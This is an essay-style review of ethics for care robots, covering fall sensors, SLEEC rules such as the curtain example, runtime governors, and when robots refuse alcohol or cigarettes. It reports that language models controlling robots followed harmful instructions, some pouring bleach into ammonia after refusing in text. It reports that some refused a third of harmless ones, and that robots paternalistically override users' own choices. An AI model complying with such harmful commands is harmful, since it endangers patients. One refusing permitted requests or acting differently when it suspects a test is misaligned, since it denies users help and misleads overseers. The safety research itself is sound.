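The simulated robot relied on elapsed time because it could not tell what had happened. A sensor that recognised falls would give it better evidence, and such sensors do very well in laboratories. *A Comparative Overview of Technological Advances in Fall Detection Systems* (2025) cites a system that detected 99.05 percent of falls and correctly dismissed 99.68 percent of other movements. But the review calls false alarms a critical limitation in real use, because sitting down abruptly can look like a fall.

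Even if a system performed as well in a home as in the laboratory, it would raise many false alarms, because ordinary movements are much more common than falls. Suppose it has to judge 200 movements a day and the person falls once a month. At 99.68 percent, it would wrongly report about 19 falls for every real one. *Exploring the Feasibility of Fall Detection Using Bluetooth Low Energy Channel Sounding* (2026) prioritizes catching every fall, on the grounds that a missed fall is worse than an occasional false alarm. That is true of a single alarm, but relatives who have already responded to 19 false alarms may be slower to respond to the next one.

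Two experiments from autumn 2026 used sensors that could suit a bathroom better than a robot's camera. *Real-Time Fall Detection in Indoor Environments Using FMCW Radar* (2026) describes a radar device that raises an alarm only when two separate programs agree. The device detected 13 of 14 falls in recordings it had not trained on, with no false alarms. With so few falls, the true rate could be between about 69 and 99 percent, and the device still needs testing with older adults and in real homes. *Vision–Floor Sensor Fusion for Non-Wearable Indoor Fall Detection* (2026) combined tracking of body movement with force sensors in the floor. The system detected 72 of 80 staged falls by eight people and gave two false alarms, both when someone lay down quickly. The floor sensors often picked up only a weak signal from slow collapses, which is worrying because a person who feels faint may slide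 down a wall.

Wearable devices can go into the bathroom with the person if she keeps them on. Gorce and Jacquier-Bret (2025), in *Fall Detection in Elderly People*, found that sensors in the home, alone or combined with wearables, performed best. *The evolution of trends and technology in wearable sensors* (2026) found that wearables detected 60 to 100 percent of falls among people with neurodegenerative diseases, depending on the study. Devices correctly dismissed 67 to 100 percent of other movements in the 53 studies that reported this figure, so a family could not assume that false alarms would be rare.

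Better detection also has yet to show a clear benefit to health. *Digital Healthcare Approaches for Fall Detection and Prediction in Older Adults* (2025) reviewed trials in hospitals and long-term care and found no confirmation that detection systems reduce falls or injuries. Of nine studies that counted falls, only one found a significant reduction. However, an alarm that sounds after someone has fallen is mainly meant to shorten the time they spend on the floor, so the number of falls is a harsh test of its value.

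A radar sensor on the bathroom wall could let the robot stay outside until there was some sign of trouble. The woman would have to agree to the sensor separately, because she may feel that it is just another way for the robot to follow her in. The sensor would miss some emergencies, such as a stroke that leaves her sitting upright on the toilet, so the robot would still need to notice when she had been gone a long time and ask through the door if she was all right.

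## Opening the curtains for someone undressed: rules with exceptions

Designers can also write exceptions into a rule before the robot starts work, so that it doesn't have to decide on the spot whether to break the rule, as the robot outside the bathroom had to. Suppose a woman tells her care robot to open the curtains. The robot should open them unless she is undressed, in which case it should leave them closed and explain why. But if she is undressed and highly distressed, it should open them.

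In *From Pluralistic Normative Principles to Autonomous-Agent Rules*, Townsend, Paterson and colleagues (2022) used this example to show how to turn broad principles such as privacy into instructions for a machine. They call these instructions SLEEC rules because they cover social, legal, ethical, empathetic and cultural concerns. Each rule states a default and its exceptions in words that a carer or lawyer can read, whereas the Andersons' robot learned its principle from judged cases and the rule-bending robot consulted stored cases before setting a rule aside.

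### Drawing up the rule

The curtain rule is for a robot that helps someone dress at home. It has cameras, understands speech, controls the curtains and can call a remote support team. Townsend and colleagues want its users, carers, lawyers, ethicists and engineers to write its rules together, in five stages:

1. They choose the principles that matter for the job, here autonomy, privacy and avoiding harm.
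2. They find a practical stand-in for each principle and link it to something the robot can do. Following instructions stands in for autonomy, which gives a first draft: when the user tells the robot to open the curtains, it opens them.
3. They look for ways the draft could cause harm. Someone outside might see the user undressed.
4. They decide which principle matters more in that situation and write an exception. Here they put privacy first, so the robot refuses if she is undressed.
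5. They record how the exception affects each principle and check the new version for further problems. A refusal might upset her badly, so they add the exception for distress.

The group repeats the last three stages until more changes would add nothing useful. Townsend and colleagues record that refusing to open the curtains for an undressed user protects her privacy but harms her autonomy and mental health, while opening them when she is distressed helps her autonomy and mental health but harms her privacy. They also mention that the finished rule can wrongly stop the robot from opening the curtains for an undressed user at night with the lights off, when nobody can see in. They call the method a proof of concept and accept that no group will think of every exception.

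The bigger problem is that the robot protects the woman's privacy against her own wishes. A 45-year-old may open her bedroom curtains in whatever she is wearing, and Sorell and Draper's test would give an older woman the same freedom. She may have forgotten that she is undressed, but the robot could tell her and ask whether to go ahead. Under the rule as written, the robot refuses when she asks calmly but obeys when she is highly distressed, so she may learn that she has to get upset to be obeyed.

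### The rule in if-then form

A computer needs a more exact version of the rule, partly because "unless" is ambiguous. Troquard, De Sanctis and colleagues (2024), in *Social, Legal, Ethical, Empathetic, and Cultural Rules*, give the example "Ana attends the meeting unless she is in Rome". If she is in Rome, she might miss the meeting or join remotely. SLEEC rules avoid this ambiguity by adding "in which case" and an instruction. The researchers also had to distinguish between the user telling the robot to do something and the robot telling the user a fact.

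With these points settled, the curtain rule becomes:

```
IF she asks the robot to open the curtains
    IF she is dressed
        open them
    ELSE IF she is highly distressed
        open them
    ELSE
        keep them closed and explain why
```

| Has she asked? | Is she dressed? | Is she highly distressed? | What the robot must do |
|---|---|---|---|
| Yes | Yes | No | Open the curtains |
| Yes | Yes | Yes | Open the curtains |
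| Yes | No | No | Keep them closed and explain why |
| Yes | No | Yes | Open the curtains |
| No | Yes or no | Yes or no | Nothing under this rule |

The order of the exceptions matters because each one applies only if all the earlier ones do. Suppose someone reversed the two exceptions, so that the rule became "open the curtains, unless she is highly distressed, in which case open them, unless she is undressed, in which case keep them closed". The robot would then open the curtains for an undressed woman if she was calm but refuse if she was highly distressed.

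Rule writers don't need to use the nested form. Townsend, Parnell and colleagues (2025) kept "unless" in *Normative conflict resolution through human–autonomous agent interaction* on the advice of lawyers, ethicists, sociologists and psychologists. They also found "unless" easier to read when a rule has several exceptions.

### Checking a set of rules for mistakes

A rule that makes sense alone may not work alongside others. Calinescu, Cavalcanti and colleagues (2026), in *Social, Legal, Ethical, Empathetic and Cultural Norm Operationalisation for AI Agents*, illustrate this with ALMI, a prototype home robot for people with mild cognitive and physical impairments. It helps its user cook pasta and calls for help in an emergency. Two of its rules are:

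- When the smoke alarm sounds, call emergency support within two minutes.
- When someone is on the floor, call emergency support within four minutes, unless the person doesn't agree, in which case don't call for four minutes.

These rules can conflict. Suppose a man falls and refuses help, and the smoke alarm sounds a minute later. The smoke rule requires a call by the third minute after his fall, but the fall rule forbids one until the fourth. Software can find such conflicts by translating the rules into a timed model and searching for a sequence of events in which the robot can't obey both rules.

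Calinescu and colleagues suggest shortening the ban on calling to one minute. This removes the conflict, but it also weakens the man's refusal when there is no smoke, because after a minute the rule no longer stops the robot from calling. It would be better for a smoke alarm to cancel the ban, and the alarm does have priority in their description of the running robot.

A rule is redundant if removing it would not allow the robot to do anything new. *LEGOS-SLEEC* (Kolyakov, Marsso and colleagues, 2025) presents a tool that checks for this and other faults. The paper's version of the smoke rule allows five minutes for the call. If a team's rule set also included the two-minute version, the five-minute rule would be redundant, because a robot that calls within two minutes always obeys it. Redundancy does no harm at first, but someone who later relaxed the two-minute rule might not realise that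 the five-minute rule still applied.

The curtain rule has a gap, meaning that the robot can obey every rule and still let something bad happen. If a dressed woman asks for the curtains to be open, the robot opens them, and she may then undress in front of the window. To find this gap, the team has to tell the software that being undressed with the curtains open is a concern. Townsend and colleagues have another rule that partly fills the gap, which requires the robot to close the curtains when dressing the user, except on the third floor or above. That wouldn't help a woman who undresses by herself, or one whose fourth-floor bedroom faces another block of flats.

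Rules can also be too strict. ALMI's original fall rule forbade the robot from calling for help unless the person agreed, so it could never do so for someone unconscious. Calinescu and colleagues changed the rule so that the ban applies only if the person is responsive. The robot then needs a way to check responsiveness, such as asking "Are you okay?" and waiting for a reply.

Kolyakov and colleagues tested an early version of LEGOS-SLEEC with eight people from different professions, including a doctor, a lawyer and two engineers. They wrote 233 rules for various systems, and the tool found 40 problems, about one for every six rules. This is a strong argument for checking rules, although the 40 problems include harmless repetition as well as conflicts.

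The participants found the tool's explanations hard to use because they listed every sensor reading at every moment. In one ALMI conflict, only three of the 15 readings mattered. A new version showed only the relevant readings. Four people tried both versions, and with the new one they resolved conflicts in 43 percent less time and gaps in 52 percent less, on average. But each person worked on different problems with each version, and the new one also autocompleted what they typed, so clearer explanations alone may save less time.

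A robot may break its rules even if they are consistent. Calinescu and colleagues describe a design in which ALMI finishes its current job before responding to an emergency. Software that checked this design against the rules found that if the user fell while the robot was fetching ingredients, the robot could call for help after five minutes instead of four. Engineers can correct such a mistake before they build the robot.

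### Enforcing nine rules while a robot runs

De Sanctis, Filippone and colleagues built an ethical governor that applies SLEEC rules while a robot is working (*Runtime Enforcement for Operationalizing Ethics in Autonomous Systems*, 2026). They wrote nine rules for a humanoid robot in a rehabilitation centre, where patients with diabetes follow a strict diet and exercise programme. The governor turns sensor readings into conditions such as "the user is not exercising", selects the instruction that applies, and sends it to the robot, overriding the robot's planned action.

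When a patient asks for food outside mealtimes, one rule has the robot explain why they can't eat yet. If the patient's glucose is low, the robot instead gives them an approved snack and informs the nurse. This exception avoids the danger, raised by Stegner and Mutlu's candy example, of refusing sugar to someone who urgently needs it. The robot holds every other patient to the diet. The researchers record that refusing food harms the patient's dignity and autonomy, but they include no exception for a patient who understands the risk and wants to eat anyway.

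In tests on 750 randomly generated combinations of conditions, the governor chose the right instruction every time. The robot received its instruction an average of 76.1 milliseconds after a simulated change in the situation. The longest delay was 104 milliseconds, too short for someone waiting for a snack to notice.

In tests with up to 60 artificial rules and 1,200 clauses, doubling the number of clauses made the rule-evaluating program take about four times as long. But it took only about 15 milliseconds on a set about as large as the biggest published one the researchers considered, which has 39 rules, so speed is unlikely to be a problem.

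The perfect score shows that the governor follows the rules as written, not that the rules are good. The mealtime rule has a worrying flaw:

| Situation | Instruction |
|---|---|
| The patient isn't ready to eat | Remind them |
| Unless they are asleep | Wake them gently, and alert the nurse if this takes over five minutes |
| Unless they are in REM sleep, the stage with the most vivid dreams | Let them sleep and inform the nurse |
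| Unless they are at risk of dangerously low blood sugar | Alert the nurse |

Each exception depends on the ones before it, so the warning about low blood sugar takes effect only if the patient is in REM sleep. A patient who is awake and at the same risk just gets a reminder to eat. A separate rule that alerts the nurse about low blood sugar in any situation would make the rule set safer.

The exercise rule has a similar order, this time on purpose. If a patient stops before finishing the repetitions, the robot encourages them. If it has already done so, it asks what they want to do. If the patient has a physical problem, the robot suspends the session and alerts the nurse only after taking both steps. De Sanctis and colleagues wanted to avoid needless interruptions, and say the robot's main program should handle severe problems. Even so, if a patient stops because their knee hurts, the robot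 will first encourage them to continue.

The 750 tests gave the robot the conditions directly, so it never had to work out whether someone was tired, asleep or in pain. The researchers demonstrated the exercise rule on ARI, a real humanoid robot. That prototype could show exercises and ask for the patient's choice, but it couldn't yet handle time limits such as the one-minute rest between exercises.

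### Degrees of dress and distress

The curtain rule treats "undressed" and "highly distressed" as yes-or-no conditions, though they often aren't. *Fuzzy Representation of Norms* (Assadi and Inverardi, 2026) uses fuzzy logic, in which a statement can be partly true, with a value between 0 and 1.

For clothing, the user gives each type of garment a score and sets the total that counts as dressed. In one example, the threshold is 0.8. A T-shirt scores 0.4 and trousers 0.5, so the two are enough only when worn together. A nightgown scores 0.8 and is enough on its own. A sock and a hat total 0.23, and extra socks don't raise the total. The scores let the woman decide what being dressed means to her, which matters if, for example, she wouldn't want a neighbour to see her without a headscarf.

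The robot estimates distress from age, blood pressure, heart rate and body temperature. It has a table of rules that assign low, medium or high distress to different combinations of these, with values of 0.2, 0.5 and 0.8. Several rules may fit the same person to different degrees, so the robot takes a weighted average:

distress = (sum of each rule's value × its weight) / (sum of the weights)

A rule's weight is how well its worst-matching condition fits the person. The robot opens the curtains for an undressed user if the result is above 0.6. In Assadi and Inverardi's example, the result is 0.635, which they interpret as high distress.

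That interpretation is doubtful. If only medium and high rules apply, a score of 0.635 means that the medium rules have 55 percent of the weight and the high rules 45 percent:

0.55 × 0.5 + 0.45 × 0.8 = 0.635

With a threshold of 0.6, the robot treats her as highly distressed when the high rules have only a third of the weight. That may be sensible if the aim is to avoid ignoring someone who is suffering, but setting the threshold requires a judgment about how much distress should outweigh privacy, which the arithmetic doesn't settle.

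The measurements are a weaker part of the method. A fever could raise a calm woman's score, and a woman who is crying quietly might have normal readings. Some heart medicines also keep the pulse slow. For a 40-year-old, the example counts a heart rate as fully high only above 180 beats a minute, about the maximum most people of that age reach in hard exercise. An argument about curtains would raise few people's heart rate that far. Assadi and Inverardi did not test the scores on people, so nobody knows how often they would match what a carer would see.

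### Recognition, ranking and the right to change a rule

A robot that wrongly classifies the woman as dressed may expose her to people in the street. If it makes the opposite mistake, it refuses a reasonable request and tells a fully clothed woman that she is undressed. The programs that Troquard and colleagues wrote also treat any unrecorded fact as false. So if the camera couldn't see her and the robot had no information about her mood, it would treat her as undressed and calm, and refuse to open the curtains.

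Better cameras would reduce these errors, but a robot that watches her dress to protect her from being seen is itself intruding on her privacy. She knows what she is wearing, so the robot should ask her if she can answer, and use its sensors mainly when she can't. It should assess distress the same way, since "I need some light, I can't breathe in here" is better evidence than her temperature.

Deciding which exception comes first is a moral judgement. In their 2025 paper, Townsend and colleagues leave it to stakeholders, and the robot only carries out the ranking those stakeholders have agreed on. Townsend and colleagues don't think preventing harm should always come first, because the harm may be trivial and the loss of autonomy serious. They ask the stakeholders to use the philosopher John Rawls's "veil of ignorance", which means choosing rules as if they didn't know what their own position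 would be under them. A lawyer who imagines she might be the person in the bedroom will probably write a fairer rule, but she still has to guess what that person wants. The actual user can say that she cares more about the morning sun than about the neighbours seeing her.

If stakeholders discuss a robot's rules and still can't agree on them, Calinescu and colleagues would cancel the robot. They count this as a good outcome because it keeps a harmful machine out of use. That is reasonable for a robot that might ignore a fire, but cancelling a dressing robot over the curtains would be excessive when each user could choose her own setting.

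Who takes part also matters. De Sanctis and colleagues had four academics who had published on SLEEC methods review the diabetes rules. The reviewers improved the rules, but disagreed about whether asking for consent before sharing a patient's data protected autonomy or was simply a legal requirement. No patients or nurses reviewed the rules, and a nurse might have asked why the alert for low blood sugar depended on the patient being asleep.

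Changing a rule is technically easy. De Sanctis and colleagues' governor can load revised rules while the robot is running, without changes to the main program. In their design, though, experts write the rules and an administrator manages the system. They suggest that a later version could let the user negotiate over an instruction or how the robot carries it out, but they haven't built this.

A user should be able to change a rule that mainly protects her own privacy. The woman could tell the robot, "Open the curtains whenever I ask, whatever I'm wearing," and software could check at once whether this conflicted with her other rules. She shouldn't be able to switch off the smoke rule as freely, because a fire also endangers her neighbours. If she loses the capacity to decide about the curtains, someone who knows her could help set the rule, starting from how she used to keep the curtains.

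## Cigarettes and alcohol: when a robot is asked for something harmful

A woman who asks a robot to open her curtains while she is undressed risks little more than embarrassment. Alcohol and cigarettes can do lasting damage, so a robot has a stronger reason to refuse to bring them than to refuse Marie water. But adults buy alcohol and cigarettes every day without justifying it to anyone.

### Emma's drink and who owns the robot

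Robohub's *Should a care robot bring an alcoholic a drink?* (2015) reports a poll about two imaginary patients. Emma is a 68-year-old alcoholic who is too frail to fetch things or cook, so a robot does this for her. Her doctor has advised her to quit drinking, but she orders the robot to bring her a drink. Jack is 42 and severely obese, and a stroke has left him unable to move his right side. His doctor has told him to eat healthily, but he orders the robot to bring him junk food. Respondents chose how often the robot should obey (never, sometimes, often or always) if the patient owned it and if someone else did.

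There were 325 responses. More than three quarters wanted the patient's own robot to obey at least some of the time. Fewer than half wanted this when somebody else owned the robot. Almost half of those who chose "always" for the patient's own robot switched to "never" for somebody else's. Respondents split evenly when asked directly whether ownership should matter. These results are compatible, since the people who changed their answers may be the ones who thought ownership should matter.

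The sample in the Open Roboethics initiative's *Should ownership influence decision making of a care robot?* is a weak guide to public opinion. The organisers invited readers of their website to vote, so people interested in robots were probably overrepresented. The published results don't show how many respondents were old, ill or reliant on someone else to bring them a drink.

Ownership is also a poor principle, because it would give a pensioner who borrows a robot less say over her drinking than a richer neighbour who owns one and has the same liver disease. Ownership may be a proxy for what the parties agreed to when the robot arrived, which is a more reasonable basis. A hospital could fairly lend out a robot on the condition that it won't carry alcohol. That condition would only inconvenience a woman who can walk to the cupboard, but Emma can't, so it would stop her drinking unless someone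 else brought her alcohol.

Some respondents looked for a compromise. One wanted the robot to "reject once, twice, whatever" and then obey. Another wanted the patient and doctor to go through the programming together. Involving a doctor is also medically safer. A heavy drinker who stops suddenly can have seizures, so a robot that cut off Emma's supply overnight could put her in immediate danger.

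### Mohammed's bag

*ICRA Roboethics Challenge 2023 Intelligent Disobedience in an Elderly Care Home* (Paster, Rogers and colleagues, 2023) proposes a procedure for deciding when a robot should refuse a request. The idea of intelligent disobedience comes from guide dogs, which learn to ignore unsafe commands. The paper's example is Mohammed, an imaginary care home resident with breathing problems and depression. He misses smoking, which the home forbids. He asks the robot to help him relax and to fetch his bag from another room, and the bag may contain cigarettes.

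The robot goes through five steps:

1. **Lasting goals.** The designers give the robot goals that stay constant, here Mohammed's physical and mental health.
2. **Present goal.** The robot works out what he wants now, which is to relax.
3. **Inferred plan.** It works out how he means to do so. It knows of three ways to relax: chewing gum, meditating and smoking. It offers him gum that is already in the room. When he insists on the bag, it concludes that he wants a cigarette.
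4. **Consistency check.** It compares this plan with the lasting goals. Smoking could make his breathing worse, although a refusal could deepen his depression.
5. **Mediation.** It looks for another way to meet his present goal, or refuses. It might say that it can't bring the bag and suggest meditation, gum or a talk with a nurse. It would tell a visitor only that the home doesn't allow smoking.

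Suppose the bag contains no cigarettes and Mohammed wants his phone. The robot's list of ways to relax doesn't include phones, so it takes his rejection of the gum as a sign that he wants to smoke. But he would insist just as firmly on his phone, and his insistence is evidence of a craving only if he is more likely to insist when he wants a cigarette than when he wants something else.

The last two steps can't correct this mistake. The consistency check finds a conflict that doesn't exist, and during mediation the robot offers more gum to a man who wants to ring his sister. It is also keeping his property from him, and if he gets annoyed, it may take that as further evidence of craving.

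Paster and colleagues acknowledge that the bag might hold a phone. They also criticise their scheme for assuming that Mohammed shares the goal of protecting his health, when he might choose to smoke if it were up to him. Better information would solve the problem of the phone, but a robot that understood exactly what he wanted could still refuse because somebody else had made health its lasting goal. *The seven troubles with norm-compliant robots* makes a similar objection to letting preselected experts choose the norms that a robot enforces for people's own good. Paster and colleagues suggested testing the scheme in a simulation and a role-playing video game, but reported no results.

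A simple improvement would be for the robot to ask Mohammed what he needs from the bag. He might lie, but the robot would only be fetching a bag, not lighting a cigarette. It could bring the bag, remind him of the rule and call staff if he started to smoke. If he uses supplemental oxygen, a flame near him could cause a serious fire, so staff would have good reason to keep lighters elsewhere.

Liedo uses "paternalism" to mean only interference for the person's own good. It is therefore paternalistic for a robot to keep Emma from a drink for the sake of her health, but not to stop Mohammed from smoking in a shared lounge to protect the other residents.

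Slavkovik, Farrell and colleagues (2026) similarly argue in *Towards Responsibly Non-Compliant Machines* that users should be able to override a refusal that protects only themselves, but not one that protects others. One of their examples is a robot that won't bring its owner a beer because he is an alcoholic. They rank six refusals by how acceptable it would be for the user to disagree, and this one is the second most open to challenge, after a cleaning robot that won't clean up a spill because another robot is due to clean that floor.

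Slavkovik and colleagues propose that the robot give its reasons and that anyone who overrides it accept liability. If the robot's objection is ethical, the person would override it through a dialogue. That could work for an unusual request, but Emma shouldn't have to persuade the robot every evening.

### When inferring works better than obeying

People sometimes order things they don't really want. Milli, Hadfield-Menell and colleagues (2017), in *Should Robots be Obedient?*, compared a robot that always follows orders with one that uses past orders to estimate a person's preferences and then acts on the estimate. In their model, people usually order the option they value most but sometimes make mistakes. The probability that someone orders a particular option is proportional to

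e^(value/β)

where a higher β means more mistakes.

Here is an illustrative example. A woman has either tea or whisky every evening. When she is alone, tea is worth 2 to her and whisky only 1, because whisky spoils her sleep. If β is 1, the probability that she orders tea is

e² / (e² + e¹) ≈ 0.73

She therefore orders whisky by mistake on 27 percent of those evenings. The obedient robot brings it, so the average value of what she gets is 0.73 × 2 + 0.27 × 1 = 1.73. The other robot has learned that she prefers tea and always brings it, so the average value is 2.

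Now suppose a friend visits three evenings a week, and sharing a whisky with him is worth 3. Tea is still worth 2. On those evenings she orders whisky 73 percent of the time. If the robot doesn't account for whether the friend is there, it records only that she orders tea on 53 percent of all evenings, so it concludes that she prefers tea and brings it every time.

| Robot | Alone, four evenings | With her friend, three evenings | Average for the week |
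|---|---|---|---|
| Obeys every order | 1.73 | 2.73 | 2.16 |
| Infers her preferences but ignores company | 2 | 2 | 2 |
| Infers her preferences and considers company | 2 | 3 | 2.43 |

The robot that best understands her also serves her best, but the robot that ignores whether she has company does worse than one that simply obeys her, because it confidently gives her tea while her friend is there.

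Milli and colleagues proved that if a robot has an accurate model of a person, acting on its best estimate of what they want never does worse on average than obeying them, and does better if the person makes mistakes. The more mistakes someone makes, the more the robot can eventually gain by disobeying, although it takes longer to learn what they want. In simulations, a robot whose model left out something the person cared about disobeyed too often and could do worse than an obedient robot. A robot whose model included irrelevant considerations was more obedient and still eventually learned the person's preferences. Designers who are unsure whether something matters to a person should therefore include it in the model.

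The researchers also tested a safeguard in which the robot obeyed the first ten orders while checking whether they fit its model. If they often didn't, the robot treated the model as incomplete and kept obeying. The researchers concluded that robots should eventually decide for themselves when to follow orders, but should err on the side of obedience for now.

### Is Emma making a mistake?

Some orders are plainly mistakes. In TIME's *Why Robots Need to be Able to Say 'No'*, the computer scientist Matthias Scheutz imagines a forgetful owner who tells a robot to wash "dirty clothes" that have just come out of the washing machine. The robot only has to mention that the clothes have just been washed, and the owner will probably be glad it did.

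Emma's request is different because she knows what she is asking for and has heard her doctor's advice. That advice is evidence about her health, not her preferences. An unwise choice doesn't by itself show that she lacks decision-making capacity, a principle written into law in some countries.

Addiction makes Emma's preferences harder to identify. The philosopher Harry Frankfurt distinguished an unwilling addict, who wishes his craving didn't move him to take the drug, from a willing one, who is content with it. If Emma is unwilling, her order is in a sense a mistake by her own standards. If she is willing, the order reflects her preference, though her doctor dislikes it.

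Emma's orders can't show which kind of drinker she is, because both kinds ask for whisky every night. The method that Milli and colleagues studied would mislead the robot here. It assumes that mistakes are random, so a person's real preference becomes clear over time. But a craving pushes in the same direction every evening. After a hundred orders, the robot would be almost certain that Emma valued the drink, even if she regretted it every morning.

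A robot that considered only her health would make the opposite error and treat every order as a mistake. Like the robot that ignored the visiting friend, it would overlook things that might matter to her, such as pleasure, company or relief from a bad day.

Emma's statements about her drinking are better evidence of what she wants when she is sober and not craving alcohol. If she wants to cut down, she and her doctor could set a limit that avoids sudden withdrawal. The robot might pour two measures and remind her of the limit when she asks for a third. She could also decide in advance that any change to the limit would take effect only the next morning. The robot could then refuse the third measure on the basis of her own decision. If she says she has thought about it and would rather go on drinking, the robot should normally bring the drink.

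How much Emma has already drunk also matters. She may be quite able to decide about a first glass but less able after five, when she is also more likely to fall or forget that she has taken a sleeping tablet. The robot therefore has a better reason to refuse the sixth drink than the first, and like a bartender, it can make that distinction without deciding how she should live.

### How to phrase a refusal

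A robot that refuses a request should make the reason clear. In *Why and How Robots Should Say 'No'*, Briggs, Williams and colleagues list five conditions for accepting a command: the robot knows how to do the task, is physically able to do it, can do it now, has a role that obliges it to, and would break no moral or social rule by doing so. Emma's request meets the first three. If the robot says "I can't", she might reasonably think its arm is broken. "You asked me to stop at two" is more honest and gives her a reason she can dispute.

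Research with older people has looked more at how robots phrase advice than at how they refuse. Hammer, Lugrin and colleagues (2016), in *Investigating Politeness Strategies and Their Persuasiveness for a Robotic Elderly Assistant*, recruited 14 residents of a German retirement home, ten of whom finished the study. The other four found it too tiring. A small robot with an expressive face gave three pieces of advice, each in eight different wordings: drink some water, open the window and go for a walk. Twenty younger adults had already rated the same wordings as written text. These are the average politeness ratings for four of them, where higher is more polite:

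| Wording | Younger adults | Retirement home residents |
|---|---|---|
| "Drink some water" | 2.27 | 4.58 |
| "Did you think about drinking some water?" | 3.58 | 5.58 |
| "We should drink some water" | 4.98 | 5.10 |
| "How about drinking some water?" | 5.78 | 5.80 |

The residents found questions significantly more polite than commands, but they minded commands much less than the younger adults did. This may be partly because the residents heard a friendly robot, while the younger adults read the text. The wording made no significant difference to how persuasive the residents found the advice. A robot can therefore probably phrase advice as a question without becoming less persuasive, though ten people are too few to settle this, and nobody measured whether the residents drank the water.

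Kuzmenko and Shvai's *When Robots Say No* (2025) did test refusals, but its 54 participants were 22 on average and most lived in Ukraine. Participants read about risky requests, such as a supervisor telling a robot to lift an overloaded crate. The robot obeyed, refused while expressing concern, or refused and offered a safer alternative. On a scale from 1 to 7, participants' trust averaged 2.84 for obeying, 6.11 for the concerned refusal and 6.20 for the alternative. Nobody rated a plain "no", so the study can't show how much the concern or the alternative added.

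The result also may not apply to Emma. Offering a trolley helps a supervisor who wants the crate moved, but offering Emma tea when she wants whisky ignores her request. The best alternative depends on why she wants the whisky. If she is lonely, the robot could offer to call a friend, without making the drink conditional on the call.

Kuzmenko and Shvai also trained simulated robots to respond to risky commands. When they removed the options to ask for clarification or suggest something else, the share of risky commands that the robots obeyed with harmful results rose from 1.7 to 5.0 percent. This supports asking Mohammed about his bag. However, Briggs and colleagues cite research in which a robot that asked for clarification about an improper command, instead of rejecting it, could have a bad influence on the person and on bystanders. Asking "Which neighbour's medicine do you want?" sounds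 like an offer to steal it, but asking Mohammed what he needs from his bag doesn't suggest that the robot is willing to do something wrong.

They also describe an experiment similar to the poll respondent's idea of refusing a few times and then obeying. A small humanoid robot had just built a tower of red cans when a participant told it to knock the tower down. The robot protested, and if the participant persisted, it eventually acted distressed. It obeyed after three repeated requests. Briggs and colleagues say such studies show that a robot's objections can dissuade people.

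A robot that looked heartbroken every time Emma asked for a drink would have the same fault as the Care-O-bot's sad face. One clear reminder would be fairer.

*GrandGuard* (2026), a safety benchmark for chatbots used by older people, also instructs a chatbot to explain a risk briefly, say why it can't comply, and make the refusal gentler when the danger is emotional, physical, financial or medical. Raters judge whether an answer could plausibly lead to harm. If designers applied that test to a robot, pouring Emma a whisky would fail however carefully she had made her decision, and a gentle tone would not make an unjustified refusal fairer.

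### Robots run by language models

Language models can now plan a robot's actions from ordinary speech, so whether the robot refuses a harmful request may depend on the model's safety training as well as on rules written for its job. In *Benchmarking the Safety of Large Language Models for Robotic Health Attendant Control*, Nakao and Takemoto (2026) gave 72 models control of a simulated robot in a room with three patients, a nurse and a visitor. They tested the models with 270 harmful instructions, such as to ignore an emergency alarm, give one patient another's medicine or push someone out of bed. They used another language model to assess whether each response broke the American Medical Association's ethical principles.

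On average, the models broke at least one principle in 54.4 percent of cases, with a range from 6.3 to 98.1 percent. The median was 23.7 percent for proprietary models and 72.8 percent for open-weight models, which anyone can download. Newer models and larger open-weight models did better. Extra training on medical material did not significantly improve results overall. The models were more likely to follow plausible-sounding instructions, such as adjusting a medical device, than openly destructive ones.

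Nakao and Takemoto also tried reminding the 17 worst models to be responsible, but their average violation rate fell only from 90.1 to 84.6 percent. With the reminder, one small medical model refused 96.3 percent of harmless instructions, up from 7 percent.

Without the reminder, the 72 models refused an average of 11.9 percent of harmless instructions. Some of the safer models refused far more, including Claude Opus 4.6, which refused 33.5 percent. A care robot that refused a third of harmless instructions would be frustrating to live with, and its user might stop asking it for help.

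None of the nine categories of harmful instruction covers a patient's request for something she knows is risky for herself. The harmless instructions don't cover such a request either, because the researchers wrote them to promote patients' safety and welfare. A robot that refused Emma every drink could therefore get a perfect score on both tests.

Nakao and Takemoto assessed plans and assumed the robot would carry them out correctly. Sun, Leet and colleagues (2026), in *Refuses in Chat, Complies with Arms*, used newer models to control a real two-armed robot, though not in a care setting. They told the robot to stab a doll, put a can of compressed air on a burner, push a screwdriver into a toaster, put a lithium battery pack in water, and pour ammonia and bleach into the same cup, which produces toxic gas.

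Seven leading models refused 73 percent of such requests in text, but only 19 percent when they controlled the robot's grippers in simulation. Six of them refused in 18 percent of 612 trials when they controlled the physical robot's grippers. Three models refused in 41 percent of another 252 trials when they controlled its joints directly. OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol refused every request in text but none on the physical robot.

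The models often failed to recognise an object, or recognised it but didn't work out what would happen. Claude Fable 5.1 read both the ammonia and bleach labels in 21 of the 22 trials in which it controlled the grippers, but in 18 of those 21 it still tried to pour. No model mentioned pressure, fire or an explosion in the 174 trials in which models went ahead with the can and the burner, although the same models cited these dangers in text. Each task had only one wording, so other wordings might produce different rates. Sun and colleagues add that models may refuse more often when a request looks like a test, so they might refuse even less often in ordinary use.

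These failures matter for care because someone with poor eyesight or memory could easily ask a robot to mix two cleaning products. Unlike Emma, she would almost certainly be making a mistake by her own standards and would want the robot to stop her. A care robot should therefore have a separate check for known household hazards, so that her safety doesn't depend on the language model identifying what is in the bottles.

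## ElliQ: a companion that must ask before it promotes a goal

ElliQ is a tabletop robot that works almost entirely by talking. It has no arms and can't move around, so it couldn't bring Emma a whisky or mix two cleaning products. The Israeli company Intuition Robotics designed it for older people who live alone, both to keep them company and to encourage healthier habits. These two jobs can conflict, because a friend might drop a subject that a health coach would raise again.

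### How it starts a conversation

ElliQ looks like a small table lamp with a touchscreen beside it. It has no face, but its head lights up and swivels towards the user when it talks. *ElliQ, an AI-Driven Social Robot to Alleviate Loneliness* (Broadbent, Loveys and colleagues, 2024) explains that the robot senses its surroundings through a camera and a microphone. Its software uses the time of day, the mood of what the user says and their responses to earlier suggestions to decide whether to speak and what to propose, such as a breathing exercise, a quiz or a call to a relative. The robot now runs on large language models, which allow freer conversation.

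OPB's *Would you leave grandma with a companion robot?* (2023) describes a widow in Washington State who asks ElliQ to go out for coffee with her. The robot suggests Venice, plays café music and shows gondolas on its screen while she drinks her own coffee. Fortune (2023) interviewed a widow in New York who had fallen in her TV room. ElliQ heard her call out and rang a neighbour, then the widow's daughter in another state.

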